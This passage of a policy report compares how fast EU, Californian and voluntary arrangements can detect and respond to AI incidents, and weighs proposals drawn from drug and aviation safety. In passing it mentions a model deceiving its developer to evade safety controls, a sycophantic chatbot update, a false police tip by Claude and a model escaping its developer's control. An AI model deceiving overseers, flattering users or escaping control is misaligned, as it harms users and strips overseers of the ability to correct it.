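Once Article 73 applies in practice, a national authority will have seven days from receiving a report to take "appropriate measures", which can include taking the product off the market. The standard EU route for a medicine takes about five months from a validated signal to a recommendation. This comparison makes the AI Act look better than it should, because PRAC's five months start after someone has checked the evidence, while an AI authority may have only an incomplete first report. The authority might reasonably choose a temporary restriction, but it could also decide that waiting is the appropriate measure.

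Providers must also tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause of the incident. Rolling the system back to an earlier version might count as such an alteration. The requirement need not cause much delay, since a company can send a short notice and save a copy of the faulty version.

The Commission can request that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 93 sets no deadline for the Commission to act, and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider,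 which could produce a quick agreement or add several weeks.

California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from companies that break SB 53, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. But a developer that reports an incident on time and leaves the model in use has met its reporting duty. The state has more control over robotaxis than over the most capable AI models because robotaxi companies need a permit.

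### Voluntary commitments and outside assessors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 (the administration calls all AI "super intelligence"). They have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

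None of these deadlines requires a company to report an incident. An auditor could still shorten the reporting delay by finding that a company had failed to search some of its records, but this depends on how much the auditor is allowed to see.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious AI incidents. This could help because developers have apparently overlooked warnings from each other's products, as they did after the Belgian chatbot case in 2023. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Axios reported that the United States and China have a separate arrangement, announced in September, that includes a channel for AI incidents.

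#### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to find incidents the companies have missed. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

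OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These limits need not slow the company's own response, because it can act on a finding before anyone publishes it. They matter more to regulators, other developers and users, who might learn about a fault late or without the details they need to check their own products.

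METR's staff at Anthropic are only partly comparable to bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can penalise the bank. METR's staff are there by agreement and cannot order Anthropic to do anything. They can also read only a tiny share of its transcripts. Still, Anthropic found its fourth security incident only because staff were gathering files for METR, so even a few outsiders asking for records can help.

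The table shows which delay each arrangement could shorten. None has a long enough record to show that it does.

| Arrangement | Delay it could shorten | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Filing deadlines | Response, by informing the authority sooner | They start only when the developer knows |
| Article 72 monitoring | Reporting and assessment | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| The code's duty to check outside sources | Reporting and assessment | Voluntary, with no set method of analysis |
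| California's public portal | Reporting | Excludes most harms that users see |
| Seven-day limit for national authorities | Response | Postponed in practice; a weak measure may be enough |
| The Commission's power over general-purpose models | Response | No deadline |
| White House accord | Possibly reporting and assessment, through auditors | The December and January deadlines do not cover incident reports |
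| Paris Call alerts | Assessment, at other companies | No deadline; major developers are missing |
| Embedded assessors | Reporting and assessment | Few people, with no power to order changes |

### Proposals for finding harms sooner

#### Adverse event reporting

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a government system for reporting harms from AI, modelled partly on those for vaccines and aviation. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The agency running the system would start with a tightly defined set of harms and expand the set as it learned from the reports.

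SB 53, which became law three months later, follows part of this design. It requires developers to report incidents and lets the public report them too, but for the same narrow set of incidents. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted the agency to share reports with regulators that already have authority over the harm. For example, a report of biased lending could go to a financial regulator with the power to stop it. Sharing reports would partly make up for the emergency office's lack of power over products.

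One of their suggestions is to exempt a developer from mandatory reporting if it tests its model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This would probably do more harm than good, because incident reports exist largely to catch the harms that such tests miss. A drug company still has to report serious reactions after a large and successful trial.

#### Reports from individual users

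*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for people to report bad experiences with a particular AI product. The organisation running the reporting system combines the reports over time and acts when they reveal a pattern. For example, reports about ChatGPT might show that the newest model is dangerously sycophantic, and the response might be a rollback.

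They point out that users did something similar informally in April 2025, when complaints on social media helped OpenAI notice that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong. But people share funny or shocking failures that almost anyone can reproduce. A fault that leads a model to give bad medication advice to a few hundred people with kidney disease is unlikely to go viral.

The incident databases collect news stories about every kind of AI. If each report were tied to a product, an analyst with enough reports could compare chatbots by disproportionality analysis. Users could also attach the conversation and the model version, which might make their reports more complete than most drug reports. But under-reporting and publicity would distort the reports, as they distort drug reports.

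It also matters who runs the reporting system. Dai and colleagues consider the developer, an organisation that uses the product, and an outside body such as a government or non-profit. The developer knows how many people use each version and can roll one back, but it has a commercial interest in deciding that a pattern is harmless. An outside body avoids that conflict but would need the developer's usage figures. It might be sensible to send every report to both. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so nobody has shown that one would find harms sooner.

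#### Monitoring medical algorithms

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) suggests adapting drug-safety methods to AI systems in healthcare. Healthcare is probably the easiest place to start, because hospitals already record what later happens to patients, while chatbot companies have no comparable records of their users. If an algorithm wrongly clears a patient of cancer, the later diagnosis will often be in the same hospital records.

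*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* proposes writing the monitoring plan before anyone uses the system. The plan would set out how well the system normally performs, how often staff will check it, which results trigger an alert, who is responsible, and when to roll the system back or retire it. Measuring normal performance first would provide a background rate. Naming a responsible person would make it harder for a warning to go unanswered, as a warning about benfluorex did.

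#### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Near misses may be far more common than injuries, so a pattern can appear among them sooner. In our earlier example, the test raised an alarm after about 36 cases. If a fault causes 100 near misses for every injury, there is about a 70% chance that the monitor would count 36 near misses before anyone was hurt.

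Aviation has long collected such reports. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the American aviation regulator, so people can describe a mistake without reporting it directly to the agency that might punish them.

Current AI laws make little use of near misses. Under the EU's code, developers are expected to provide data on them only as part of a serious incident report, after the harm has happened. SB 53 goes further in one respect, since a developer may have to report that a model deceived it to evade safety controls even if nobody was hurt.

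A near-miss system needs a clear definition of a near miss. The OECD monitor's category of hazards would be too broad. A more useful definition would require an identifiable failure, such as Claude's false police tip, but not actual damage.

#### Staged release and stopping rules

A developer can also limit the damage by releasing a new version to a few users first. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harm in our example from 10 to 20 per million users a week, and the company needs five days to respond after an alarm. If a billion users get the update at once, it harms about 7,200 people before the company stops it. If the company starts with 1% of users and compares them with another 1% on the old version, detection takes about three days instead of 18 minutes, but the update harms only about 110 people.

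This works only if the company measures the right outcome and the harm appears during the trial period. OpenAI tried its flattering update on a small group first, but looked mainly at whether those users liked it. A longer first stage would catch more harms that are slow to appear, but it would also delay improvements for everyone else, which matters if the new version fixes a dangerous fault in the old one.

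A stopping rule agreed before release could speed up the response. For example, a company might commit to rolling back a new version if it gives dangerous answers to users in crisis at twice the old version's rate and the evidence passes a set threshold. Staff would not then have to argue about the threshold after the company had announced the product. The Commission could require such rules in its template for Article 72 plans, although this would cover only high-risk systems. Since a rollback can itself do harm, the rule should let a named person overrule it if they give their reasons in writing.

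### Objections

Regulators could receive far more reports than they can read. If one in 10,000 of a chatbot's billion users sent a report each week, regulators would receive over five million a year, about three times what EudraVigilance received in 2025. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad reporting criteria have hidden real signals in other systems. They also cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years.

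They propose starting with narrow criteria, but they also expect reporting to reveal harms that nobody anticipated, and a narrow form would exclude many of those. Both aims can be met if developers must report a short list of harms and users can report anything. Software could group similar user reports, and staff could read a sample from each group. For now, California's criteria are so narrow that the state may receive too few reports to show any pattern.

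Companies may also be less candid if a report can be used against them in court. The Commission's reporting template, published in November 2025, addresses this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. A victim's lawyer could still use the facts in the report, so a cautious company might describe them as vaguely as the form allows.

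Bommasani and colleagues suggest legal protection for those who report, noting evidence that compliance is low even with some mandatory systems, such as the one for vaccine reactions. But too much protection could hide evidence from the people harmed, and the public learned about most of the chatbot deaths through lawsuits. A law could instead bar courts from treating a prompt report as proof of fault, while leaving the company's transcripts and internal messages available as evidence. It could also make the penalty for hiding an incident larger than the likely cost of reporting it.

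Keeping incident reports confidential is easier to defend when the authority that reads them can act on them. In California, the public cannot see the reports, and the office that receives them has no power to restrict the model involved.

A more basic limit is that reporting comes too late if the first incident causes irreversible harm on a large scale. Drug monitoring is meant to protect later patients, after some have already been harmed and someone has noticed a pattern. That approach fails if the first case is an epidemic started with a model's help, or a model that permanently escapes its developer's control. A report 15 days later might help investigators, but it would not undo the harm. Authorities also cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

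Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that reporting can replace other ways of assessing risk. Some reports could arrive before a disaster. Developers may use a model internally before releasing it, and SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The Commission can also demand safeguards before any incident if its own evaluation of a model raises serious concern.

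These measures help only if the danger shows up in an evaluation or a near miss. Protection against a catastrophe without such warnings would have to come mainly before release, through tighter security, limits on what the model can do, or a decision not to release it. Drug companies need a regulator's approval to sell a medicine, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model.
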